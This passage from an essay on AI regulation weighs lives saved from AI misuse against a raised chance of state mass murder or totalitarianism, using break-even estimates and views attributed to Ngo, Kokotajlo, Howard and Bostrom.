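| 500,000 | 25 points | no increase is large enough |
| 50,000 | 2.5 points | 25 points |
| 5,000 | 0.25 points | 2.5 points |

Licensing a few AI companies seems unlikely to raise the probability of mass murder by the state by 25 percentage points. An increase of a quarter of a point is much more plausible, especially if the rule includes surveillance of personal computers. If AI misuse would kill no more people than terrorism has, even a perfect rule would prevent only about 10,000 deaths a year, and a half-point increase in the probability of state mass murder would cancel that benefit. People who agree about the risk from governments can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same rule if they disagree about the risk from misuse.

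Other assumptions can lower the break-even increase. If oppression under the regime is as bad as another 2.5 million deaths a year, the increase drops from 25 points to 11. It also drops if the regime would outlast the rule's benefits. Suppose the rule prevents 500,000 deaths a year for 20 years, until vaccines and other defences catch up, but the regime would last for a century. The rule then saves 10 million lives and the regime would take 200 million, so the break-even increase is 5 points. It would be close to zero if AI made the regime permanent, although it would move just as far in the other direction if the rule prevented human extinction.

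People disagree even about whether regulating AI would make totalitarianism more or less likely. In the discussion of Tabarrok's post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that rules strict enough to satisfy the most worried people have a significant chance of leading to totalitarianism, or of leaving AI safety to governments that would handle it worse than companies. Kokotajlo supports some kinds of regulation partly because he thinks they would make totalitarianism less likely. His reporting rule, for example, is meant to stop anyone, including a government, from developing very powerful AI in secret. If he is right, such a rule would reduce the risks of both totalitarianism and misuse, with no trade-off between them. Howard fears that strict rules would worsen both risks, with misuse becoming more dangerous because the rules would keep AI from the people who could use it to defend everyone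 else.

Some measures against misuse would give a ruler hardly any new power. Bostrom suggests background checks for workers in certain laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine. A dictator would gain little from a list of DNA customers. These measures would pass the break-even test if they prevented just a few hundred expected deaths a year and made an abusive regime less than about a hundredth of a percentage point more likely.
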